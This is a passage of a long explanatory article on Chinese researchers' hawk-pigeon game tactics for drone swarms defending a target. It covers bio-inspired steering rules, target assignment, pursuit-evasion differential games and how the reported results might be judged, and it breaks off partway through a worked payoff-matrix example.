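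The hawks are a looser analogy. Their steering is well documented, but they hunt for food and don't guard a base. At the New Mexico cave, they caught a bat in 31% of attacks and seemed to have eaten their fill before the bats had finished coming out. A hawk that misses can try another bat, but a defender may lose the base after one miss. The engineers also mostly invented the idea of five hawks dividing five pigeons among themselves, since none of these experiments involved a team of hawks dividing up a flock. Harris's hawks do hunt in groups in the wild, but Brighton and Taylor studied their individual steering, and Sankey and colleagues used one falcon against up to 34 pigeons.

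The engineers still have a sensible reason to look at animals. A central controller has to collect every drone's position, work out a plan and send it back, and the system fails if the radio link does. A bird in a flock follows simple rules for responding to a few neighbours. He and colleagues argue that applying such rules to drones is an important way to coordinate a swarm. The pigeons, for example, responded in the same way in flocks of eight and of 34, so the rules didn't need rewriting as the group grew. A drone using Papadopoulou and colleagues' escape rule also wouldn't have to measure its distance to the pursuer.

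Simple local rules didn't have to come from fieldwork. The computer scientist Craig Reynolds published a flocking program that used such rules in 1987, for animation, long before anyone had GPS tracks of a pigeon flock under attack. Natural selection has tested the birds' own rules, but only for how well they help animals with birds' bodies and senses survive and breed. Drones can share their positions by radio and look in every direction, and their operators may accept losing four if a fifth gets through. A rule that keeps pigeons alive could therefore work poorly for drones. To find out, engineers have to compare it with rules that have nothing to do with birds.

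## How does the simulated fight work, step by step?

In each cycle of the simulation, every defender chooses an attacker and steers to intercept it, while the attackers adjust their course towards the target. The program then moves all the drones and removes any attacker that a defender has caught.

The April 2024 patent has not been identified, so the closest published account of the method is *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense*, from 2023. Its abstract names the method's parts but gives no formulas. The worked examples here use textbook rules and invented numbers to show what each part has to do. The team's own rules may well differ.

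Beihang University's January 2021 application lists the steps in order: setting up the battlefield, controlling how the drones move, then choosing strategies with a payoff matrix. The 2023 abstract doesn't mention a payoff matrix. It describes "attack tactics" and "pursuit strategies" for the defenders, which probably means one set of rules for choosing a target and another for chasing it.

### The starting layout

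The programmers first place the target and both swarms. The 2023 abstract gives no numbers or positions, and says only that the team tried "different scenarios".

The drones' starting positions can decide a fight before any drone makes a choice. Suppose five defenders form an even ring around a base and five attackers arrive together from the north. Only one or two defenders are in the way, and the rest have to fly round. If the defenders instead start in a line north of the base, all five meet the attack, but an attack from the south would reach the base unopposed. This is why the 2023 paper also analyses starting positions.

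### What each drone knows

To choose a target, a defender needs at least a rough estimate of the attackers' positions and speeds. The drones in the 2021 application rely on "local perception and information interaction". The 2023 abstract describes the decision-making as distributed, so each drone decides for itself.

We can't tell from that how much information each drone has. Five defenders could each have every drone's exact position and still decide separately. Giving them all the positions is easiest in a simulation, because the program already stores them. To imitate real sensors, the programmers would have to hide some of that information from each drone or add errors to it.

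Defenders can know every attacker's exact position without knowing where it is going. They can guess if there is only one base, but with several possible targets they may not know until late. *Hawk-rabbit game architecture for unmanned aerial vehicle swarm multi-target defense* (Yue and Zhang, 2025) presents a rival method built around this problem. It gives each possible interception a range of values, where lower is better. For example, a defender might need 12 seconds to reach an attacker if it is heading for one base and 20 if it is heading for another, so the range is 12 to 20. Another attacker's range might be 15 to 16. A rule that favors the better worst case would choose the second attacker, and one that favors the better best case would choose the first.

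### How a defender picks a victim

A program can rank attackers by giving each one a score. In air-combat research, the score usually combines distance, speed, height and the angle between the two aircraft. The programmers decide how much each of these counts.

According to the Journal, the hawks choose the most vulnerable enemy aircraft. That could be a poor rule for a drone guarding a base. Suppose attacker X is 60 seconds from the base and a defender can catch it in 8 seconds, while attacker Y is 20 seconds from the base and would take 15 seconds to catch. The rule would send the defender after X first because X is easier to catch. Y would then be 12 seconds from the base, and if the defender still needed 15 seconds to catch it, it would be too late. If the defender caught Y first, X would still be 45 seconds from the base.

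When drones are defending a target, a sensible score for choosing which opponent to attack has to include how dangerous each opponent is as well as how easy it is to defeat. "Vulnerable" may be the newspaper's shorthand for a score that combines the two. If the five-on-five test had no base to defend, attacking the easiest opponent first would be reasonable.

Defenders recalculate each attacker's score as the drones move. When two attackers score almost the same, a defender may turn towards one, switch to the other when its score becomes slightly better, and catch neither. Programmers often prevent this by making a drone keep its current target unless another is better by a clear margin.

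### How the defenders avoid all chasing the same one

If every defender uses the same scoring rule, several may choose the same attacker and leave other attackers unopposed. The simplest fix is to let the defender with the best score keep that target while the other defenders move to their next choice.

This can waste a good opportunity. Suppose defender A needs 10 seconds to reach attacker X and 11 to reach Y, while B needs 12 seconds to reach X and 50 to reach Y. Both prefer X. A has the better score and keeps X, so B is left with a 50-second chase. If A took Y instead, it would lose one second and B would save 38.

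In an auction method, the drones find that swap by bidding. Each bids what it would lose by taking its second choice, so B outbids A for X and A goes after Y. The drones can do this without a commander by exchanging a few numbers. Yue and Zhang's paper lists auctions among its subjects.

Duan's group has used more than one method to assign defenders to attackers. Beihang University's May 2021 application uses a pigeon-inspired search, while Tong and colleagues use a grouping strategy. Grouping allows more than one defender per attacker, which is useful when the defenders outnumber the attackers or when an attacker could easily dodge a single pursuer. The 2023 abstract doesn't describe how its hawks divide up the pigeons.

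### How a defender steers

Once the defender has chosen a target, it must set a course. Chasing from behind is slow, because a defender flying at 25 metres per second gains only 5 metres per second on an attacker fleeing at 20. If it starts 100 metres behind, it needs 20 seconds to catch up, and the attacker covers 400 metres in that time. If the two drones fly straight at each other instead, they close the 100 metres in just over two seconds.

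A defender does better by aiming for where the two paths will cross. It can estimate that point from the attacker's position and velocity, updating the estimate whenever the attacker turns. It can also use proportional navigation, as falcons do, without calculating a meeting point. The 2023 abstract does not specify a steering law.

### How the attackers move and react

The homing attackers in the 2023 paper could use the same kind of weighted sum as Papadopoulou and colleagues' model of a pigeon flock, with a pull towards the target:

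acceleration = pull towards the target + matching the neighbours' direction + staying near the neighbours + keeping a safe distance from them

To react to pursuit, a drone also needs a push away from the nearest defender. Suppose a pigeon has a pull of 2 south towards a base, a pull of 1 west towards its companions, and a push of 3 east, away from an approaching hawk. These add up to 2 south and 2 east, so the pigeon veers south-east. It still gets closer to the base but drifts away from its flock. When the hawk leaves, the sum becomes 2 south and 1 west, and the pigeon heads back towards the others.

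The pigeon's behavior depends heavily on the strengths the programmers choose. If they double the fear of hawks to 6, the pigeon accelerates 5 to the east and only 2 to the south, so it mostly flees. If they set it to zero, the pigeon flies home as though no hawk existed. Very bold attackers are easy to intercept because they are predictable, while very timid ones may survive for a long time without threatening the base. It is unclear from the abstract where Duan's pigeons fall between those extremes.

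The group has built reactions to an enemy into other models. In 2022, He and colleagues steered both teams with equations based on predators and prey. The 2024 review of bird-inspired swarms, by He, Duan and colleagues, proposes a way to control how a swarm shifts from one pattern of behaviour to another. Applied to the attackers, this method could make the flock fly home in formation until a hawk gets close, then scatter.

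### What counts as a capture, and when the fight ends

If the defender captures an attacker by coming within a set distance of it, as in most pursuit models, it doesn't have to aim a weapon that could misfire. A capture distance of 2 metres means the defender has to hit the attacker or come very close, while at 50 metres it only has to reach the same area, which is more like having a weapon that always works.

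The time step also affects captures. Two drones approaching head-on at 25 and 20 metres per second get 4.5 metres closer in a tenth of a second. If the program checks the distance only once per step and the capture distance is 2 metres, the drones can pass each other between checks without triggering a capture. A programmer can avoid this by using shorter steps or calculating the drones' closest approach during each step.

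Another choice is whether a hawk survives capturing a pigeon. A drone that rams its target can do so only once, while one that fires something can go on to the next target. Five hawks can beat five pigeons either way. If there are fewer hawks than pigeons, the hawks can't win by ramming unless one collision destroys several pigeons.

The attackers usually win if one of them reaches the target, and the defenders win if they capture every attacker first. Some programs require a certain number of attackers to get through, and many add a time limit, after which the fight counts as a draw or a win for the defence. The 2023 abstract gives a win rate, so the team must have used some rule of this kind.

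### A toy round with two hawks and three pigeons

All the numbers in this example are invented. Hawks fly at 25 metres per second and pigeons at 20. The map below shows each drone's distance in metres from a base at the centre.

| | At the start | Ten seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk A** | 200 west, 250 north | 88 west, 474 north |
| **Hawk B** | 300 east, 250 north | 412 east, 474 north |
| **Pigeon 1** | 400 west, 750 north | 306 west, 574 north |
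| **Pigeon 2** | 650 north | 200 east, 650 north |
| **Pigeon 3** | 500 east, 650 north | 700 east, 650 north |

Each hawk scores each pigeon by adding two distances:

score = distance from hawk to pigeon + distance from pigeon to base

Hawks prefer the pigeon with the lowest score, which favours pigeons close to the hawk and close to the base. Pigeon 2 starts 200 metres east and 400 metres north of hawk A, so it is 447 metres away. Adding its 650-metre distance from the base gives a score of 1,097. The table shows all the scores, with each hawk's final choice in bold.

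| | Pigeon 1 | Pigeon 2 | Pigeon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk A, at the start** | 1,389 | **1,097** | 1,626 |
| **Hawk B, at the start** | 1,710 | 1,150 | **1,267** |
| **Hawk A, ten seconds later** | **890** | 1,018 | 1,763 |
| **Hawk B, ten seconds later** | 1,375 | **956** | 1,293 |

At the start, both hawks prefer pigeon 2. Hawk A has the lower score, so it keeps pigeon 2 and hawk B takes pigeon 3. Neither hawk chases pigeon 1.

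To keep the arithmetic short, this example has the hawks fly for ten seconds towards the places where they saw their targets before deciding again. A real program would update their decisions far more often. The two hunted pigeons turn due east to escape. Pigeon 1 flies straight at the base and gets 200 metres closer.

Both hawks now switch targets. Pigeon 2 has fled from hawk A into hawk B's area, while pigeon 1 has come within 240 metres of hawk A. Hawk A therefore goes after pigeon 1 and hawk B after pigeon 2, with no conflict to resolve. Neither hawk is chasing pigeon 3 now, but its escape has increased its distance from the base from 820 to 955 metres. The hawks haven't caught anything yet, but they have delayed the attack by making two pigeons dodge.

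Suppose all three pigeons now stop dodging and fly straight at the base. Pigeon 1 is west-north-west of hawk A, but the hawk turns almost due west because their paths will cross there about 6 seconds later. Hawk B catches pigeon 2 after about 11 seconds. By then hawk A is already chasing pigeon 3, but hawk B is now closer and takes over. Hawk B catches pigeon 3 about 22 seconds after the hawks switched targets, about 520 metres from the base.

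The hawks win because each can make more than one capture. If they had to ram the pigeons, both hawks would be destroyed in the first two captures, and pigeon 3 would reach the base unopposed.

### From simple commands to a full aircraft

The pigeons in the toy round turned instantly. Real aircraft can't, and the two layers of the 2023 motion model deal with this.

The upper layer treats each drone as a moving point. The tactics produce an acceleration, and the program uses it to update the drone's velocity and then its position:

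new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × time step

new position = old position + new velocity × time step

Engineers call this a second-order integrator, because the command changes the velocity, which changes the position. If a drone is flying north at 20 metres per second and the tactics set an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared to the east, after one second it is also moving east at 5 metres per second, and its course has turned by about 14 degrees.

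The lower layer models the drone as an aircraft with six degrees of freedom. A standard model of this kind uses 12 numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. In this layer, the drone moves in response to forces such as thrust, lift, drag and weight.

Most drones can't simply push themselves sideways. They have to tilt so that part of their lift points in the direction they want to go. For a level turn, the tilt follows from

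tan(tilt) = sideways acceleration ÷ 9.8

A command to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared therefore becomes a tilt of about 27 degrees, with 12% more lift so that the drone doesn't sink. What the abstract calls the "control command converter" turns tactical commands into movements an aircraft can perform.

A drone that rolls at 80 degrees per second needs a third of a second to reach a 27-degree tilt, and at 20 metres per second it travels nearly 7 metres in that time. If the capture distance is 2 metres, the delay could decide whether a defender hits or misses. At that tilt, pigeon 2's turn from south to east would take about 6 of its 10 seconds and follow a curve with a radius of 80 metres.

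Some commands are impossible for the drone to carry out. Accelerating at 30 metres per second squared would need a tilt of 72 degrees and lift of more than three times the drone's weight. Either the tactics must stay within the aircraft's limits, or the converter must reduce the command, in which case the drone won't follow the path set by the tactics.

Duan's team presents the converter as widely usable, and it may be one of the paper's more practical contributions. Many researchers write swarm tactics for moving points because the mathematics is easier. A good converter lets them try the same tactics on a more realistic aircraft without rewriting them. However, it makes only the flight more realistic, not the sensors, radios or weapons.

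### Why separate decisions help with large swarms

According to the 2023 abstract, the method is "scalable and adaptive" and supports large swarms through distributed decision-making. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the size of the swarm. Five defenders can be paired one-to-one with five attackers in 120 ways. With 50 on each side, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

That comparison makes central planning look worse than it is. Standard methods find the best pairing without trying every possibility, and an ordinary computer can do this for 50 drones on each side in a fraction of a second. A central planner's bigger problem is that it depends on radio links.

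When each defender chooses its own target, it scores the attackers it knows about, and its workload doesn't grow with the number of defenders. It may still need to tell others which attacker it has chosen. If 50 defenders each told all the others, they would send 2,450 messages per round, compared with 20 for a group of five. If each told only its six nearest neighbours, the total would be 300, and adding more drones wouldn't increase the number each one sent.

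Coordination is worse without a central program. Two defenders that are out of contact can target the same attacker, and an attacker passing between two neighbourhoods may go undetected. Some designs therefore combine the approaches, with a central program assigning targets and each drone controlling its own flight.

A simulation is a weak test of this advantage because one computer usually calculates the decisions of every drone on both sides. The example in the 2021 application shows that a single machine can run the calculation for 100 drones. Unless the simulation includes delays and lost messages, it provides little evidence about whether 50 separate aircraft could keep their choices consistent.

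### How the method did against its rivals

Duan's team compared the hawk-pigeon tactics with other target-attacker-defender methods, which they describe as state of the art. According to the 2023 abstract, the hawk-pigeon method did better on win rate, number of captures and activity time in several scenarios. The abstract doesn't include the names of the other methods or the size of the improvement.

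The team reported all three measures, which is useful because they can disagree. In ten hypothetical fights against five attackers, where a single attacker reaching the base means defeat, one method might catch all five attackers in six fights and none in the other four. It would make 30 captures and win 60% of the time. Another method might catch four of the five in every fight, making 40 captures but never winning. The first method is clearly better for a base that can't survive one hit.

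Activity time is harder to interpret because the abstract doesn't define it. It may be the length of the fight, or the time the drones spend manoeuvring. A short fight is good for the defenders if they win, but a fight is also short when the attackers get through quickly, so the measure is most informative when it covers only fights the defenders won.

More runs also make it easier to tell whether one method is better than another. If one method wins 18 fights out of 20 and another wins 15, the difference could easily be luck in the starting positions, but luck couldn't plausibly explain 900 wins against 750 in 1,000 fights each.

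If the attackers in these comparisons followed the team's own pigeon model, the team had designed both the defence and the attack it faced. Many rival methods are built to counter an attacker that always makes its best possible move, so they can be slower against a flock that simply flies home. The hawk tactics might then win because they suit predictable attackers, and do worse against clever ones. A fair comparison would include attackers that neither the team nor its rivals had designed for.

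Two years later, Yue and Zhang reported that their hawk-rabbit game pursues attackers more efficiently than the hawk-pigeon game. They cite several works under the hawk-pigeon name, so they may not have compared their game with the exact version in the 2023 paper. Their problem is also somewhat different, with several targets and attackers whose destination is uncertain. A method designed for one known target would be at a disadvantage there, and the older methods may have been at a similar disadvantage when Duan's team tested them against its pigeons.

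## How do the engineers work out which side should win?

In simple cases, engineers can tell who should win a chase from the drones' speeds and starting positions, without simulating it. They use the theory of differential games, in which players steer continuously and move according to equations. Tong and colleagues' 2024 paper on eagles and pigeons applies this theory directly. The 2023 hawk-pigeon paper has a related result, a map of the starting positions from which one side can force a win, called the victory zone.

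### Isaacs's target-guarding problem

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *Differential Games II* (1954), Isaacs examined how to define such a game mathematically. His 1965 book includes the target-guarding problem, the ancestor of Beihang's game.

The problem has one attacker, one defender and a fixed target. Isaacs scored the game by the distance between the target and the point where the defender catches the attacker. The defender tries to maximize this distance, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

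He assumed that both players move at the same speed. The points they can reach at the same moment form a straight line, halfway between them and at right angles to the line joining them. The attacker can safely reach anything on its own side. If the target is on the defender's side, both players should head for the point on the dividing line nearest to the target. If the attacker goes anywhere else, the defender can catch it farther from the target, while a defender that strays from this point lets the attacker get closer and perhaps reach the target.

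This pair of strategies is a saddle point, because neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The value of the game is the score when both sides play this way, and the value function gives that score for every arrangement of the players.

### The circle around the slower drone

Venkatesan and Sinha, in *The Target Guarding Problem Revisited* (2014), worked out what happens when the speeds differ. Suppose an attacker at position 0 flies at 20 metres per second, and a defender 90 metres to its east flies at 25. They reach a point at the same moment if

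(attacker's distance to the point) ÷ 20 = (defender's distance to the point) ÷ 25

Two points on the line through both drones satisfy this. One is 40 metres east of the attacker, where the drones meet after 2 seconds if they fly straight at each other. The other is 360 metres west, where the defender catches up after 18 seconds if the attacker flies directly away.

To find the points off that line, call a point's distance east of the attacker x and its distance north y. Squaring both sides gives

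(x² + y²) ÷ 400 = ((x − 90)² + y²) ÷ 625

which rearranges to

(x + 160)² + y² = 200²

This is a circle with a radius of 200 metres, centred 160 metres west of the attacker. It crosses the line at −360 and 40, as it should. It also passes through the point 120 metres due north of the attacker. The defender is 150 metres from that point, and both drones need 6 seconds to reach it.

Mathematicians call this an Apollonius circle. The attacker can reach any point inside it before the defender can. The attacker can reach a target at 30 metres first, because it needs 1.5 seconds and the defender needs 2.4. The defender can protect a target at 60 metres, because it needs 1.2 seconds to get there and the attacker needs 3.

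If the two speeds are nearly equal, the circle is very large, and at equal speeds it becomes Isaacs's straight line. If the attacker is faster, the circle surrounds the defender instead. Venkatesan and Sinha show that a faster attacker can reach any point by first manoeuvring around the defender, so a lone defender's best option is to go to the target and wait there.

In three dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere with the same centre and radius. Lee and Bakolas (2021), in *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space*, solved the game for any number of dimensions and any convex target (one with no dents or gaps). The defender wins if the sphere and the target don't overlap. The value of the game is then the shortest distance between them.

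For the target at 60 metres, the value is 20 metres. Both drones should fly to the point at 40 metres, where the defender catches the attacker. When the target is at 30 metres, the defender can't win against good play, so Lee and Bakolas have it aim instead to be as close as possible when the attacker arrives. Here it gets within 22.5 metres.

### Checking that no better strategy exists

The circle suggests how both sides should play, but a drawing can't rule out a better manoeuvre. To rule one out, mathematicians check that the value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

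Write V for the value, v for a drone's speed and u for the direction in which it flies. For the target-guarding game, the equation is

min over the attacker's u, max over the defender's u, of (v_defender × ∇V_defender · u_defender + v_attacker × ∇V_attacker · u_attacker) = 0

∇V is an arrow that points in the direction a drone must move to raise V fastest, and its length is the increase in V per metre. The dot measures how closely the drone's heading matches that arrow, so each term is the rate at which one drone's movement changes V. The defender picks the heading that raises V fastest, and the attacker picks the one that lowers it fastest. If V is the value of the game, the two effects cancel.

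In the example with the target at 60, each metre the attacker flies towards the target lowers V by 5/9 of a metre. Each metre the defender flies towards the attacker raises it by 4/9. The attacker flies at 20 metres per second and the defender at 25, so

25 × 4/9 − 20 × 5/9 = 0

and V stays at 20 metres for as long as both play well.

V changes when either side makes a mistake. If the attacker hovers for one second while the defender keeps coming, V rises from 20 to about 31 metres, and the attacker can't get that distance back unless the defender also makes a mistake. If the defender hovers instead, V falls by 11 metres per second and reaches zero after 1.8 seconds. V is therefore also a margin for error, and a defender that spots this attacker two seconds late loses a game it should have won.

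Lee and Bakolas proved that their value function, V, satisfies the equation. To do so, they had to show that V is continuously differentiable, which means that its slope has no sudden jumps. At a sharp crease in V, two headings can look equally good, and the equation alone no longer determines which one a drone should take.

### Why flying straight at the attacker can lose

If the target is 150 metres due north of the attacker in the example, it lies about 19 metres outside the circle, so the defender should be able to protect it. But an attacker flying north reaches the target in 7.5 seconds, and a defender that always heads for the attacker's current position ends up trailing behind and needs 10 seconds to catch it.

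Lee and Bakolas simulated a three-dimensional contest in which a defender guarded an egg-shaped target from an attacker half as fast. When both drones played their best strategies, they flew in straight lines and the defender won. When the defender instead chased the attacker directly from the same starting positions, the attacker eventually reached a position from which it could win, switched strategy and hit the target. In another simulation, the attacker had a winning position but lost it by heading for an arbitrary point on the target.

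An attacker can win by choosing a point inside the circle and flying straight to it, but the defender has no fixed point to aim for because it has to end up wherever the attacker goes. Researchers often stated that a faster defender could keep the capture inside the original circle, without giving a strategy that would work against every possible attacker. Dorothy, Maity and colleagues (2021) set out to resolve this difficulty in *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games*.

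Their example of what can go wrong has two targets, one on the left and one on the right. The defender follows a seemingly reasonable rule and always guards the target in more danger. The attacker flies straight up the middle. Each move the defender makes towards one target exposes the other, so its heading keeps switching between the two. Meanwhile, the circle grows until it touches a target, and the attacker wins. The crease problem arises here because the two targets together are not a convex shape.

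Dorothy and colleagues found a steering rule that avoids it. The defender flies in the direction of

(R − r) × (direction to the attacker) + k × (drift of the circle's centre)

Here R is the radius of the original circle plus a small safety margin, r is the radius of the current circle, and k is the attacker's speed divided by the defender's. The first part closes the distance. The second steers the defender towards the side to which the circle has drifted, so that it cuts the attacker off. The heading changes smoothly, so the attacker has no abrupt change to exploit.

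They proved that this rule leads to a capture inside the circle or within the chosen margin around it, whatever the attacker does. With a margin of 10 metres, the defender would save the target 150 metres to the north. Dorothy and colleagues call their guaranteed time limit conservative. In the example it is almost two minutes, while an attacker fleeing in a straight line would last only 18 seconds.

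### What the circle leaves out

The calculation treats drones as points that can turn instantly. With the sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared used earlier, a defender flying at 25 metres per second has a turning radius of 125 metres and takes almost 16 seconds to turn round. If the drones start 90 metres apart, the direction they are facing could matter more than anything the circle accounts for. The approximation is much better when they start several kilometres apart.

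This model also assumes that the defender must touch the attacker to stop it. If the defender only had to come within 10 metres, the attacker would fly 35.6 metres before being caught head-on, instead of 40, and 320 metres if it fled, instead of 360. The boundary would no longer be a circle. Venkatesan and Sinha found that the defender's possible capture positions lie on a curve described by a twelfth-degree polynomial, and they recommend ignoring the capture distance when it is tiny compared with the distance flown.

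Both sides are also assumed to know exactly where the other is, but the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's plans. Under Dorothy and colleagues' rule, the two drones are never farther apart than they were at the start, so an attacker that starts within range of the defender's sensor stays within range. Their proof doesn't cover a sensor that gives wrong positions or a camera that mistakes a bird for a drone.

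### The victory zone in the 2023 paper

The examples so far fixed the drones' positions and moved the target, but a commander planning a defence has a fixed base and an attack that could come from anywhere. If the target is a single point, Lee and Bakolas's result means that, at these speeds, the attacker wins if its starting distance from the target is less than 0.8 times the defender's. A defender waiting 100 metres from the base therefore loses to any attacker that starts less than 80 metres from the base, but can stop any that starts farther out.

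A base with some width is harder to guard. If the base is a disc with a radius of 30 metres and the defender waits at its centre, an attacker that starts within 54 metres of the centre can reach the edge first.

According to its abstract, *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* analyses the victory zone using the time of interception and displays it with isochrones. An isochrone is a curve joining points with equal times, like a line on a map showing how far someone can travel from a station in half an hour. Here, each curve would join starting positions from which an interception takes equally long.

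The following toy version has one defender 100 metres east of a base. The attacker flies straight at the base, and the defender flies straight to the point where it can intercept the attacker. The speeds are still 20 and 25 metres per second.

| Attack comes from | Starting distance from the base for an interception after 5 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **East** | 325 metres | 550 metres |
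| **North or south** | 175 metres | 429 metres |
| **West** | 125 metres | 350 metres |

The points for 5 seconds form a lopsided loop that bulges to the east, where the defender is. An attacker that starts 325 metres east of the base meets the defender after 5 seconds, with 225 metres still to go. One that starts 125 metres west of the base also flies for 5 seconds before meeting the defender, but gets to within 25 metres of the base. The map shows where another defender would help most.

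Interception times are more practical than the circle because they don't require a neat formula. The circle doesn't apply exactly to an aircraft that has to roll before it can turn, like the one in the 2023 paper. Engineers can still run the model from hundreds of starting positions, record how long each interception takes and draw curves through the results. Duan's team could have done this or used a simpler formula for moving points.

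Whether their zone guarantees a win depends on how the calculation assumes the attackers behave. In the toy map, the 80-metre limit holds against any attacker, since none can reach the base faster than by flying straight there. The 5-second curve holds only for attackers that fly straight, because one that turned and fled from the defender would last much longer. If Duan's team calculated interception times against attackers following the pigeon homing model, their map shows where the hawks beat attackers that behave that way. A separate argument would be needed to show that the hawks could force a win against an attacker free to do anything.

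*An Isochron-Based Solution to the Target Defense Game Against a Faster Invader* (Liu and Fu, 2022) uses isochrones, or curves of equal capture time, to find a saddle point for two defenders facing one faster attacker. It treats the curves themselves as the pursuers. The curves move with the defenders, and the best defence is the one that most efficiently pushes the attacker onto curves with shorter capture times. Two slower defenders working together can therefore sometimes stop an attacker that one could not.

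### The eagle-and-pigeon paper of May 2024

Tong, Duan and Wei take the more formal approach in a paper in the Chinese journal *Control Theory and Applications*. According to the abstract, they model a contest between two groups of drones in three dimensions, define a continuously differentiable value function and prove that it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. From this they conclude that a saddle point exists, and they then use an optimal assignment method to decide which hawks chase which pigeons.

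The proof shows that, under the model's assumptions, the game has a saddle point, meaning a best strategy for each side. It doesn't mean that the hawks win, because a game can have a saddle point even if the attacker always reaches the base. Lee and Bakolas showed this for attackers that start inside their winning region.

The answer depends on what the value function measures, which the abstract doesn't specify. The title is about pursuit and escape, so one natural choice is the time until capture, which the hawk tries to shorten and the pigeon tries to prolong. If they start 90 metres apart, the pigeon does best to fly directly away and the hawk to fly straight after it, so the value is 90 ÷ (25 − 20) = 18 seconds. This value function is smooth and easy to check against the equation.

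But it would be the wrong game for guarding a base. Direct pursuit is the best way to shorten the chase against a pigeon that is only trying to survive, but the defender that used it lost the target 150 metres to the north. Dorothy and colleagues warn against using a strategy designed for capture time where the place of capture matters. If Tong's hawks are trying to shorten the chase, the proof has little bearing on whether they could defend anything.

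Tong and colleagues also report that their comparative simulations confirmed the method's effectiveness. The abstract doesn't name the rival methods or give speeds, team sizes or capture times, so the results can't be compared numerically with the Journal's five-on-five fight.

### Breaking a big fight into small ones

When there is no formula for the value, engineers can calculate it on a grid of possible positions. Each drone's position in 3D takes three numbers, so a one-on-one game has six and a five-on-five game has 30. With 100 steps for each number, the grid already has 10¹² points for one-on-one. For five-on-five it has 10⁶⁰, which is more than any computer could store.

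Solving small games and combining the results is much easier. For five hawks and five pigeons, the program needs only 25 one-on-one values, and the formula for the sphere gives each almost instantly. An assignment method then chooses the pairs with the best total, or the pairs that stop the most attackers. Tong and colleagues' grouping strategy is a version of this approach.

Splitting the fight into separate games still guarantees a successful defence if every pigeon has its own hawk, each hawk can win its game, and the hawks stick to their pigeons. This holds however cleverly the pigeons cooperate, provided they can't block or destroy a hawk.

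The engineers can no longer guarantee that their plan is the best one for the whole fight. For example, say a defender is guarding a long straight border that runs east to west. An attacker starts 100 metres north of the border, and the defender is on it, 100 metres east of the point directly south of the attacker. The attacker can win by heading for a spot on the border 75 metres west of that point, which it reaches in 6.25 seconds, while the defender needs 7. A second defender 100 metres west of the point would also lose if it were alone, because the attacker could go east.

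The two defenders can stop the attacker together. Its western gap is now only 25 metres from the second defender. If it flies straight down instead, it needs 5 seconds and both defenders need 4. A program that checked only the one-on-one games would count this attacker as unstoppable and might send both defenders elsewhere. Grouping several hawks against one pigeon can recover some of these wins, but the program must then check many more combinations.

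Groups also make the geometry harder. Against several defenders, the attacker's safe region is the overlap of several circles or spheres, and there is generally no short formula for the point in it nearest the target. A paper in Beihang's own journal, *Coordinated target defense for multi-UAVs based on exponentially averaged momentum pigeon-inspired optimization*, works out the boundary of this kind of region in three dimensions and searches for the best point with a modified pigeon-inspired optimisation algorithm. It reports better results than two other search algorithms, with each using 20 candidate points at a time. In the simplest version of the problem, though, the overlap of spheres is convex, so standard convex optimisation methods would find the exact answer and provide a more demanding comparison.

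Pigeons can also exploit the split. In the first example, an attacker that flees west keeps its defender busy for 18 seconds and is captured 360 metres away. In the one-on-one game, that is a good result for the defender. But a second attacker can fly 360 metres towards the base in those 18 seconds, and the defender is now far from the base. When attackers outnumber defenders, a defender has to start each new chase from the place where it made its last capture. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025) studies one defender in this position, using Dorothy and colleagues' guarantee about where a capture can happen.

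Reassigning hawks during the fight can help, as it did in the toy round with two hawks and three pigeons, but it weakens the proof because each saddle point is calculated as if the same two drones play to the end. The hawks may keep switching when two assignments have almost equal totals, and the slope of the best assignment's value changes abruptly where the totals are equal. So even if every small game has a smooth value function, the combined one may not, and Tong and colleagues' proof would cover the whole fight only if their formula accounts for the switching.

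The 2024 review *Group pursuit-evasion differential games* suggests mean-field games for much larger swarms. Each drone responds to the overall distribution of the others, as a driver might respond to heavy traffic without tracking every car. This keeps the calculation manageable for thousands of drones. The approximation would be poor with five on each side, because losing one drone removes a fifth of the team.

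## Were the drones trained by machine learning?

The drones probably weren't "trained" in the sense most readers would understand. The Beihang papers and patent applications closest to the Journal's story describe rules that engineers wrote and strategies that a program calculated. Their abstracts don't mention drones improving through repeated fights. The April 2024 patent remains unidentified, so it could be an exception.

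### What "trained" could mean

In Inbox.lv's version of the story, engineers "trained" both the defending and attacking drones. According to the Journal's headline, as CSET gives it, China is training weapons "With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes", which could mean that the engineers, rather than the weapons, learned from the animals.

A team that wants a pigeon drone to dodge hawks could write a rule, such as "turn away from any hawk within 50 metres", which the drone would follow the same way in every fight. The team could instead describe the fight as a game and have a program calculate the best turn from the current positions. Or it could let the pigeon start by turning at random, reward it for surviving, and have a program adjust its behaviour over thousands of simulated fights. This last method is reinforcement learning, and it is what an AI researcher would normally mean by training a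 drone.

The 2023 paper *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* mostly uses written rules, judging by its abstract, which presents tactics that the engineers designed after studying how hawks hunt. Tong, Duan and Wei's *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* calculates its strategies using a value function and an optimal assignment. Duan's earlier patent applications combine written rules with calculated strategies.

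### The January 2021 application

None of the six steps in Beihang University's January 2021 application is a training stage. Engineers design a set of attack and defence strategies for a battle between 50 red drones, which have a single base, and 50 blue drones. The program then works out a payoff matrix for the two sides and solves it for their mixed strategies, which specify how often each side should use each option.

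A much smaller, invented example shows how that calculation works. Blue attackers can approach the base from the north or the south, and red defenders must gather on one side before they know which side the attackers will choose. The table shows how many attackers the defenders stop.

| | Attackers come from the north | Attackers come from the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gather in the north** | 3 | 1 |
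| **Defenders gather in the south** | 0 | 2 |

If the defenders always gather in the north, the attackers can come from the south and lose only one drone. If the defenders always gather in the south, the attackers can come from the north and lose none. No pair of fixed choices is a saddle point, because one side would always do better by switching.

The defenders can do better by choosing at random. If they gather in the north with probability p, the average number of attackers they stop is

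3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p, against an attack from the north

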